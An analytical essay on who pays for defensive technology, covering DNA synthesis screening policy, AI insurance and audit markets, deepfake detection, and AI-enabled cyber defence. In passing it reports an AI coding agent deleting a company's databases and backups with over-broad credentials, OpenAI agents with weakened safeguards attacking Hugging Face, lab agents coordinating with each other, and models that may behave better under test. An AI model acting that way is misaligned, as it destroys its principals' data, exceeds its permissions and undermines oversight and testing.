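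### The screening rules at the end of 2026

A rule that requires every supplier to screen removes the advantage of not screening, but governments have been slow to make one. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026) and later tied screening to research funding. A 2025 executive order then directed officials to revise or replace that scheme.

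The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the details. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with a tool that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop machines that print DNA will have to refuse any job that a verified tool hasn't approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

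This should give suppliers that sell to universities a financial reason to screen, because they could lose those customers if they don't. IFP found a German supplier that had already moved to a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty.

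But the rule doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little more reason to screen than before. Because researchers need to know which suppliers have a certificate, an attacker can probably find out too, and look among those without one. IFP wanted to keep that information from attackers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that somebody could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rule doesn't cover the desktop machines that laboratories already own, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. NIST also has a lot of work to do quickly, without guaranteed funding.

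Two bills in Congress would go further. Tom Cotton's Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require all gene suppliers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI still described both bills as pending in mid-November. California has considered a similar requirement.

Britain named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025, and the EU included screening in its Biotech Act, an otherwise largely deregulatory package. But IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had not yet put such mandates into effect. By its count, the United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, so even mandates in all three would fall short of IFP's 80% target unless suppliers elsewhere also screened.

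The Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefit depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how much screening reduces that likelihood, and nobody knows either number well.

A mandate would also create customers for companies that sell screening tools. Hovde and colleagues, who argue for one, name three established commercial sellers and say that researchers with better methods struggle to raise money while the rules are uncertain. DNA suppliers told them that their biggest cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough. Clear rules would ease both problems, though free tools will keep prices low and limit what commercial sellers can earn.

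### Who would buy RAND's nine measures?

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks that combines nine measures, because attackers can get around any single one. RAND (2026) groups the measures by purpose, but they fall into different groups when sorted by who might pay for them.

| Measure | Who would pay without a government? |
|---|---|
| Limiting access to dangerous information and AI tools (three measures) | AI developers, for models they control; nobody for a model that anyone can download |
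| Screening orders and customers for biological materials | Some suppliers; most of the rest only if a rule or a customer requires it |
| Early warning of outbreaks | Hospitals, for their own patients |
| Tracing an attack to its source | Nobody |
| Rapid response to an outbreak | Some buyers of vaccines, masks and clean air, mainly for ordinary diseases |
| Monitoring how people use AI models | AI developers, for their own services |
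| Sharing warning signs between companies and governments | Nobody alone |

AI developers already pay for some of this defence. Several added safeguards in 2025 after their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Developers want to protect their reputations and their relations with governments, but this gives them a reason to safeguard only their own products. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes tests of open-weight models nearly as capable as the best closed ones, in which removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. She doesn't know whether anyone will build safeguards that resist removal.

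Sharing warnings is especially awkward economically, because a company that joins early gives away information about its customers and gets little back until others join. Companies need to share them because an attacker might ask one AI model about a virus, order DNA from two suppliers and buy equipment from a fourth company, and each of them would see something fairly innocent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that the pattern appears only when somebody combines what they saw, which requires a system that no one organisation can provide.

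The measures for early warning, tracing and response are supposed to deter attackers as well as limit the damage. A state has less reason to release a virus if it expects others to contain the outbreak quickly and identify the culprit. Buterin makes a similar argument about an AI that doesn't attack because it would probably fail. Deterrence is a nearly pure public good, so governments will have to provide most of it. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls on the American government to invest in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and methods of tracing attacks.

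### The model for three defences

The figures below are guesses for an office with 100 staff, a DNA supplier with 10,000 customers, and an antibody that a government might stockpile. The first two columns cover one year, and the antibody column covers its whole life.

| | Office air cleaning | DNA screening without a rule | Stockpiled antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (L) | $20,000 | $500,000 | $2 billion |
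| Buyer's share of the loss (b) | 37.5% | 1% | 90% |
| Seller's share of the benefit (s) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Seller's revenue | $3,750 | $2,500 | $180 million |
| Cost of the defence (C) | $3,000 | $12,000 | $400 million |
| Seller's profit | $750 | −$9,500 | −$220 million |
| Society's net gain | $17,000 | $488,000 | $1.6 billion |

For the office, the employer's benefit of $7,500 comes entirely from fewer sick days. This assumes that each employee would otherwise miss three days a year with respiratory infections, that each day costs the employer $250, and that clean air prevents a tenth of these absences. If clean air prevents only a twentieth, the seller's revenue halves to $1,875 and the business loses money. The care home trial doesn't show which of these fractions is right. A large trial in offices or schools might therefore help the industry more than a cheaper lamp would, and any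 customers who bought lamps because of the results would also get some protection against a pandemic.

AI-assisted checks have already cut the cost of DNA screening by more than 90%, but the seller of the screening tool still can't break even. A supplier that would bear only 1% of the loss wouldn't find insuring against it worthwhile at any realistic price. But if the supplier would lose $1 million of university business by not screening, it will pay the full $12,000, and the seller's problem is then competition from free tools.

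The government, as the antibody's buyer, already bears nearly all the loss, so another liability rule wouldn't help. The problem is the government's bargaining power once the company has spent the money. If the government committed in advance to pay a quarter of the benefit, revenue would rise to $450 million and the company would make $50 million. An advance market commitment is meant to do this, but after BioShield, a company would also want to know whether a later Congress could take the money back.

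## Is there a market for tools that check AI systems and detect deception?

Sellers of AI assurance can find customers without waiting for a rare disaster, unlike sellers of biological defence. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's databases and their backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent had used a credential that gave it too many permissions, and no attacker was involved. Any company that uses such agents has a reason to pay somebody to check and restrain them.

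### What the customer buys

| Product | What the customer gets | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Failure rates on the customer's own tasks | The customer |
| Monitoring | Software that records what agents do and blocks forbidden actions | The customer, and anyone the agents might harm |
| Audit | An outsider's report on whether a company does what it claims | Investors, regulators and business customers |
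| Certificate | Proof that a product or company met a fixed standard | The seller, who can show it to buyers |
| Insurance | Money after a covered loss | The policyholder |

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four ways in which markets can make AI safer. Insurers can charge more to cover risky systems, auditors can reveal what a company would rather hide, large customers can write safety standards into their contracts (procurement), and investors can examine a company's risks before investing (due diligence). They don't claim that these are enough by themselves.

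They use a standard formula for what a risky project is worth to a company:

value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose an AI project has an expected return of $10 million, σ is $6 million and λ is 0.5. The project is then worth $7 million to the company. If monitoring software halves σ, the value rises to $8.5 million, so the company would pay up to $1.5 million for the software.

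Even if the software also prevented $20 million of expected harm to outsiders, the company would still pay no more than $1.5 million, because E(X) leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately adds it, as Tomei and colleagues note. Reliability for the customer therefore sells more easily than protection of third parties. Even reliability sells badly during a boom, when companies worry less about uncertainty. If λ fell to 0.1, the same software would be worth only $300,000 to the company.

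In their real cases, markets responded to harm that people could already see. Zoom hired two security firms to examine its video-calling software after its weak encryption drew scrutiny, and it improved the encryption. BP's investors demanded more disclosure after the 2010 oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion. Investors would have had to be far more alert to demand the same before the spill.

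In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) makes a similar distinction about research. He expects companies to fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a car that crashes, because those failures cost them money, but to spend too little on three harder problems. Research into why models develop unexpected abilities is expensive and brings little immediate return. Protecting AI hardware from hostile states takes years, and no customer has clearly asked for it. When many AI agents cause harm together, it may be unclear who is responsible. The agents in AISI's laboratory that left messages and accounts for other agents were a small example of this last problem.

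Kraprayoon wants the US government to fund early research in these areas, including a fellowship programme costing about $40 million a year. That seems right for work with no foreseeable product, though demand can develop later. For example, few companies had a reason to buy monitoring for AI agents before they had agents.

### What AI insurance covers

Insurers are adding AI cover to some policies and removing it from others. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to claims arising from anybody's use of AI. Other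 insurers have kept the option of excluding AI without yet using it.

Cyber insurers have mostly done the opposite. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading ones now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, and payments that an employee makes after being fooled by a deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person). But only $500,000 of a customer's $5 million of cover may apply to AI. PocketOS might have received nothing, because insurers usually write cyber policies for losses caused by an intruder, and its agent had valid credentials.

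New products are starting to fill that gap. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without the required approval. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges among the losses the policy may cover.

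A company attacked by somebody else's AI agents, as Hugging Face was, may well be covered by an ordinary cyber policy. The law firm Stewarts, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), thinks the agents' operator has weaker cover. The operator's cyber policy won't automatically pay for attacks on other companies, and its cover for professional errors generally requires somebody to show that it did something wrong.

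The largest AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by another AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. The company has a commercial reason to estimate high, but even if its figure is ten times too high, Munich Re's limit would cover only 0.5% of the damage.

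Insurers are reluctant to cover AI mainly because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and will almost never pay more than $13 million. If all the customers rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

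Insurance could still make AI safer if insurers inspected systems before covering them. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often run simulations to see how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. Tomei and colleagues cite American property owners who installed new roofs to lower their premiums. Insurers know how much a new roof reduces losses because they have paid thousands of storm claims, but they have few AI claims to learn from. An insurer also has no financial reason to inspect for failures its policy excludes, so if it excludes those that affect everyone at once, its inspections will concentrate on ordinary errors.

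### When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the customer. Anderson saw this in the certification of security products, but his evidence came from disputes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested it experimentally in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors kept reporting figures just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

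For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had somebody else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show which mattered most. AI audits are harder to repeat than pollution measurements, since two competent auditors can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. That probably makes the auditor's independence more important, because a biased judgement is harder to expose than a false reading.

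### Do the audit laws of 2026 create paying customers?

A new Illinois law will create some demand, starting in 2028. It requires developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

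The market this creates is small, because few companies are both that large and able to train such models. If ten companies qualified and each paid $2 million a year, which is a guess at the price, auditors would earn $20 million in total. That could support a few specialist firms. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is at most 0.6% of a qualifying company's revenue. Companies will probably comply anyway, if only because investors and customers would notice a missing audit.

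The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, deals with part of the conflict of interest. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would remove that reason.

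The auditor also reports only whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which is a narrower question than whether its AI is safe. The law requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An audit can therefore expose a developer that ignores its plan, but a developer with a weak plan can pass.

The two California laws that the governor signed in September 2026 don't require anyone to buy an audit. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for official "independent verification organizations", but developers need not hire one, according to the text on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026). The law lets a court consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors, CIO Dive reports. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they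 are auditing, according to the summary on CalMatters.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created much more demand. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the immunity it offered companies from civil claims for harm caused by an AI product if a private body had certified it. Many developers would have paid well for that protection. But they would have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier, and the people harmed would have lost their claims. Legislators dropped the immunity, giving up a larger market to avoid these problems.

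### How tools against deception work

Tools that protect information face the same split between customers and everyone else. There are four main kinds, and they establish different things.

Detection software is trained on real and fake examples to recognise signs that a computer generated or altered a recording, such as odd skin texture or lips that don't quite match the sound. New generators leave different traces, so a detector that does well in the laboratory can do badly on the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that people circulated in 2024. Compared with older tests, the open-source detectors' scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but the best one for video was right only about 78% of the time, worse than human forensic experts. Williams's *Acting in Self-Defense* likewise reports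 that trained people are better than current detectors at spotting high-quality fake video. Both generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so these figures are better evidence that laboratory scores can mislead than of how well today's products work.

A second approach is to prove where genuine recordings came from. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and software companies developed, a camera computes a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check that the image still matches the signature, and editing software can add signed notes about changes. The signature proves that a particular device or program produced the file, but not that the scene was real, since a person can photograph a screen.

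So far, most viewers never see this information. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video that carried such a label to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and it put the notice in the description. The signing can fail too. In 2025, Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it hadn't taken. A missing signature is also little evidence that a recording is fake while most genuine recordings don't have one.

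Identity checks establish who is on the other end, regardless of how the picture looks. Customers typically photograph an identity card, take a selfie and move their heads so that software can confirm they are present. Fatima and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial remote identity verification products on 3,991 people. One of the better products, which worked about equally well for all the groups they compared, still rejected roughly one genuine person in ten. The study measured wrongful rejections, so it doesn't show how many impostors would get through.

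The simplest identity check is to hang up and call back on a known number. In 2024, a finance clerk at the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call in which every other participant was AI-generated. Calling back would probably have stopped the payment without anyone having to detect the fake. Because this check is almost free, nobody can build much of a business on it.

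Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that Buterin likes, is for misleading claims, whether or not a recording is fake. Volunteers write corrections and rate each other's. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the system predicts a person's rating of a note:

rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

The first term is the average rating, and the second adjusts for how generous or strict the user is. The last term measures agreement between the user's viewpoint and the note's. The remaining term, i(note), is the support that isn't due to shared views, and the system publishes a note only if this is high enough.

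In a simplified example, 90 raters lean one way (f = 1) and 10 lean the other way (f = −1). All 90 like note A and none of the 10 do, while 70% of each group like note B. A would win a simple vote, 90% to 70%. But if we ignore the first two terms, A's ratings fit i = 0.5 and f = 0.5, and B's fit i = 0.7 and f = 0, so B ranks higher.

Published Community Notes seem to be accurate, at least on Covid vaccination, the subject that researchers have checked most carefully. Allen and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA*, examined 205 notes about it and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. But more than 90% of the notes people write never appear, according to a 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, because too few raters of different views agree on them. Many also arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information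 online*, found that a note cut reposts by almost half once it appeared, but by only about 12% over the post's whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened.

### A bank will pay, but who pays for a shared sense of what is true?

Banks and large companies are good customers for these tools because fraud costs them money. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI recorded $893 million of losses from AI-enabled fraud in the United States in 2025. Where the law makes banks refund victims, as British law has done for many payment scams since October 2024, banks also have a reason to protect customers from being tricked into sending money.

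A detector can save a bank money even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank receives a million calls a month, 100 of them from impostors, and its detector catches 90% of the impostors but wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones. The bank can call every flagged customer back. If each call costs $5, the bank spends about $50,000, and if each fraud would have cost it $10,000, it avoids $900,000 in losses.

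The same detector would be nearly useless to a voter looking at a video of a politician. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, and the voter can't call the politician back to check. False alarms also do harm, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can cite them to claim the recording is fake.

There is also nobody to charge for an electorate that isn't misled, because it is a public good, like an outbreak warning. Newspapers will buy some verification tools to protect their reputations. Social platforms have mixed motives, since users may like accurate information, but a correction that halves the sharing of a popular post also reduces the activity that brings in advertising revenue. X relies on unpaid writers for Community Notes. Meta ended its paid fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and adopted a similar system, so volunteers replaced some of the few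 paid suppliers in the market.

### When a product sells without reducing serious risk

Certificates are easiest to sell when they cover something that is easy to test. ISO 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the organisation has procedures for tasks such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. Business customers find this useful, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe, and buyers may not realise this.

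Tests of the model itself have limits too. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day could still fail nearly 300 times daily. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million actions, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure. Even those results could be misleading if the model recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

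A weak certificate can also increase the danger if it leads a hospital or a power company to give an AI agent more authority. At least until something went wrong, the company that sold the certificate would still have a satisfied customer.

The best reply is that commercial work builds skills, tools and companies that can later take on harder problems. Prince and Josh, two interns at Entrepreneurs First who ran a competition for AI safety startups in 2025, argue that people in AI safety think too much about the direction of their work and too little about how much of it they can do. Startups can raise money and hire much faster than charities. Prince and Josh admit that it is hard to keep a company focused on safety as it grows. They also advertised the competition as AI "security" rather than "safety" to broaden its appeal, which suggests that people expect security to sell better.

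Investors have backed some companies of this kind. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Lakera, which protects AI applications from malicious instructions, agreed that September to be bought by the security company Check Point. Both are on Prince and Josh's list of safety-focused startups. But Lakera's customers mostly want to stop outsiders from manipulating their AI, and Check Point will decide how much effort Lakera puts into anything else.

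How far the skills carry over depends on whether the product would still work if the AI were trying to defeat it. A filter that catches invented facts in a chatbot's answers probably wouldn't, because it is designed to find unintentional mistakes. A monitor that blocks an agent from deleting a database without permission, and that the agent can't switch off, is more likely to work. Such a monitor would have saved PocketOS's data. Engineers could use much the same controls on an agent that meant harm, provided they had also tested the monitor against agents that try to get around it. Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for that extra testing.

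## How does demand for general-purpose AI affect defensive technology?

Demand for general-purpose AI makes some parts of defensive work more expensive and others much cheaper. For example, a company that builds monitors for AI agents competes for engineers and chips with companies that build the agents, which usually have more customers and can pay more. But the monitor may run on a general-purpose model that somebody else paid to train.

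### Why research follows the larger market

Economists study how inventors choose what to work on, a field they call directed technical change. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) described two opposing forces. The market size effect steers invention towards whatever is abundant, because an invention that many people can use earns more, while the price effect steers it towards whatever is scarce, because scarce things sell for more. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) adds that an early lead in a field can reinforce itself, because researchers build on that field's earlier discoveries.

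In his model, the long-run ratio between two technologies depends on the ratio between their markets:

technology ratio = constant × (market ratio)^k, where k = (σ − 1) / (1 − δσ)

σ measures how easily people can replace one technology with the other, and δ measures how much past progress in a field helps its later progress. Suppose the market for general-purpose AI quadruples relative to the market for defence. With invented values for σ and δ, the model gives these results.

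| σ | δ | k | General-purpose AI technology relative to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Doubles |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Rises 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.67 | Falls to about 40% of its old level |

In the first two rows, people can easily swap one technology for the other, so research goes to the bigger market, and an early lead makes the gap far wider. In the third row, people need both, as drivers need engines and brakes. Defence then becomes the scarcer of the two, so its price rises and researchers move into it.

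The third row is probably closer to the truth, since a chatbot can't replace an air filter and a company with more AI agents needs more monitoring. But the price of defence rises only if the people in danger will pay for it. After the Dust Bowl of the 1930s damaged farmland in the American Midwest, agricultural research shifted towards the crops that had suffered most. Farmers bore those losses themselves and bought the improved seed. When most of the loss falls on people other than the buyer, scarcity alone won't attract many researchers.

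There is good evidence that research responds to paying customers. American policies in the 1980s and 1990s expanded demand for some vaccines and protected the makers of others from lawsuits. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that clinical trials of the affected vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. She found no similar rise in patents, perhaps because companies already knew how to make the vaccines. Demand may therefore do more to get products finished than to get them invented. Acemoglu reports that medical research follows the diseases of rich countries but not those of poor ones.

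Patents also put prevention at a disadvantage, because they last for a fixed time, usually 20 years from filing. A late-stage cancer drug that takes five years to test has 15 years of protected sales left, while a preventive drug that takes 15 years to test has only five. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that this strongly favours late-stage treatments. A defence against a rare disaster is even harder to test than a preventive drug.

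AI shows signs of the same pattern. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, report that 85% of the AI applications they studied aim at general improvements to how organisations work, and only 15% at specific problems in specific sectors. In healthcare, they found plenty of work on treatment and administration but weak incentives for prevention. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) argues that private companies also have less reason than others to keep pursuing several technical approaches. If one of the neglected approaches would have been easier to secure, defenders lose that option.

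### How large is the gap in spending?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from the previous year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). No comparable total seems to exist for defensive technology. The best substitutes are Gartner's projection for cybersecurity and the sums individual startups have raised.

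| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| The four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion |
| All cyber defence spending, projected for 2025 | $213 billion |
| Cylake, secure networks for governments and others with sensitive data | $45 million |
| Cogent Security, AI agents that look for network flaws | $42 million |
| Red Queen Bio, antibody drugs | $36 million |
| Valthos, software for biological defence | $30 million |
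| Asymmetric Security, investigation of cyberattacks | $4.2 million |

The figures for Cylake and Cogent come from Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups*, and the one for Asymmetric comes from SecurityWeek. The five startups together raised about $157 million, roughly the amount the four large companies planned to spend every two hours.

That comparison is crude. Five startups don't represent the whole industry, and capital spending leaves out most salaries while including things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The cybersecurity total consists mainly of ordinary products, and it excludes fixes written by open-source volunteers, secret government work, and much of what AI developers spend on safeguards. Some spending also belongs on both sides. When a bank pays an AI developer to scan its code, it is buying defence, but the payment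 is also revenue for general-purpose AI, and the chips that run the scan are part of the $725 billion.

Totals are also a poor guide to what another dollar would achieve. Microsoft offered startups in Entrepreneurs First's def/acc cohort up to $350,000 in computing credits, nearly as much as the seven teams in DARPA's contest spent in total on computing and AI models in the final. A small company that looks for software flaws can therefore get a lot done with an amount of computing power that is tiny by a large AI developer's standards, though that amount wouldn't be enough to train a competitive model.

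Skilled people are harder to share than chips. Pay is part of the reason, and Acemoglu suggests that prestige is another, because many AI researchers most admire systems that match human abilities. Work such as fitting a monitor to a hospital's old equipment carries less prestige. Clifford, who started def/acc, now leads international affairs at Anthropic, according to his website. He still chairs Entrepreneurs First, however, and his new job is to help governments manage the arrival of powerful AI. People also move from general-purpose AI to defensive work. RunSybil, which tests networks by trying to break into them, has co-founders from OpenAI and Meta, who gained some of their experience while general-purpose AI companies were paying them.

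### When does defence gain more than attack?

Defenders benefit greatly from general-purpose models without paying to develop them. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sells for all kinds of work, to find more than 500 flaws in open-source software that experts had missed for decades. The same general abilities help with designing antibodies and writing mathematical proofs about code.

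This lowers the cost C in the model of a defensive company's revenue. If a general-purpose model did four-fifths of the work almost for free, the unprofitable defence in the first example would make money without a law or subsidy, even though its customers would bear no more of the loss than before.

*Safetywashing* (2024) argues, however, that only some safety problems shrink as models become more capable. Others persist or get worse, so people have to work on those separately. The paper recommends that researchers report how closely a safety score tracks general ability, because a close match suggests that the score would have improved without separate safety work.

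Attackers can use general-purpose models too, so cheaper defence is an overall gain only if it outweighs the extra attacks. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attacks by a. Defenders use the same AI to protect a share q of the targets, and attacks on protected targets succeed only r times as often as before. Total harm is then multiplied by

a × [1 − q × (1 − r)]

and people are better off if the result is below 1. If protection stops nine-tenths of the attacks that used to succeed (r = 0.1), this is how many targets need it.

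| Increase in attacks | Share of targets that must have protection to keep harm from rising |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 56% |
| 3-fold | 74% |
| 5-fold | 89% |
| 10-fold | 100% |

This is an optimistic case because it assumes that attackers choose targets at random and that AI makes attacks more frequent without making any single attack more likely to succeed. If attackers can tell who is unprotected, they will concentrate on those targets. A very good product that reaches half the hospitals may therefore leave hospitals as a whole worse off than before AI.

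The condition is easiest to meet for code proofs. Once a large supplier installs verified code, every customer who receives it is protected, and a better proof writer gives attackers little help. Flaw finding is harder to judge because its benefit depends on how many owners install the repairs. AI speeds up antibody design, but q stays near zero until someone tests and manufactures the drug.

CSIS expects AI code analysis to speed up both attack and defence and leave the balance between them unchanged, partly because AI also produces more code for defenders to protect. CSIS has no measurements to support this judgement, and an unchanged balance would be quite a coincidence. The table suggests that the result will differ between groups of targets, depending on how quickly each adopts the defence.

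### What happened when Anthropic entered the security market

On 20 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which searches code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to approve. Older scanners compare code with a list of known kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's tool tries to work out how the parts of a program interact, so that it can also find mistakes that aren't on such a list.

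Investors reacted at once. Shares in JFrog, which helps companies manage the software they build, fell nearly 25% that day. CrowdStrike closed nearly 8% lower and Okta more than 9% lower, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). On the next trading day, CrowdStrike and Zscaler lost around another 11%.

Most of these companies sell something other than source-code scanning. CrowdStrike detects intruders on running machines, and Okta checks who is logging in. A tool that scans source code can't detect a stolen password or a badly configured server. Analysts at Barclays said the selloff "seems incongruent", and Newcomer reported about two weeks later that the big companies' shares had mostly recovered. Investors had also sold software shares after Anthropic released a legal tool earlier in the year, so part of the fall may have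 reflected a general fear of AI.

The companies with the most to lose are those whose main business is scanning code, and CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck. All four are privately owned, so there were no public share prices to show what investors thought of their prospects.

Customers can benefit greatly when an AI developer enters the market. Suppose a specialist charges $100,000 a year for scanning, mostly to recover the cost of developing its product, and an AI developer offers similar scans for $10,000 because it has already trained the model for other purposes. Each existing customer who switches saves $90,000 a year, and companies that couldn't afford the specialist can now protect themselves. But the specialist may have to close. If investors expect this to happen again, they will hesitate to fund any defence that an AI developer could easily copy, including defences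 that the developer then never builds.

So far, investors have moved their money rather than withdrawn it. Cogent raised its $42 million at about the time of the selloff. Soon afterwards, Xbow, whose agents test networks by attacking them, was in talks for funding that would value it at just over $1 billion. Venture investors told Newcomer that code scanning faced direct competition from Anthropic, but that products customers have built into their whole networks would be hard to replace.

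### When a safeguard blocks the defender

Even a company that is satisfied with general-purpose AI for its defence needs the developer to permit that use. In July 2026, commercial providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face from using their models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's staff had to show the models thousands of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

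Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The team ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept stolen credentials and other evidence in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that attackers ignore such limits and that open models are the fastest way to equip defenders.

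A day after that article appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. It had made its models less likely to refuse cyberattacks and left off its usual filters to measure what the models could do. The case is therefore awkward for both sides of the argument, because safeguards obstructed the victim, but the attack came from models whose safeguards OpenAI had deliberately weakened. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but by then Hugging Face had already contained the attack.

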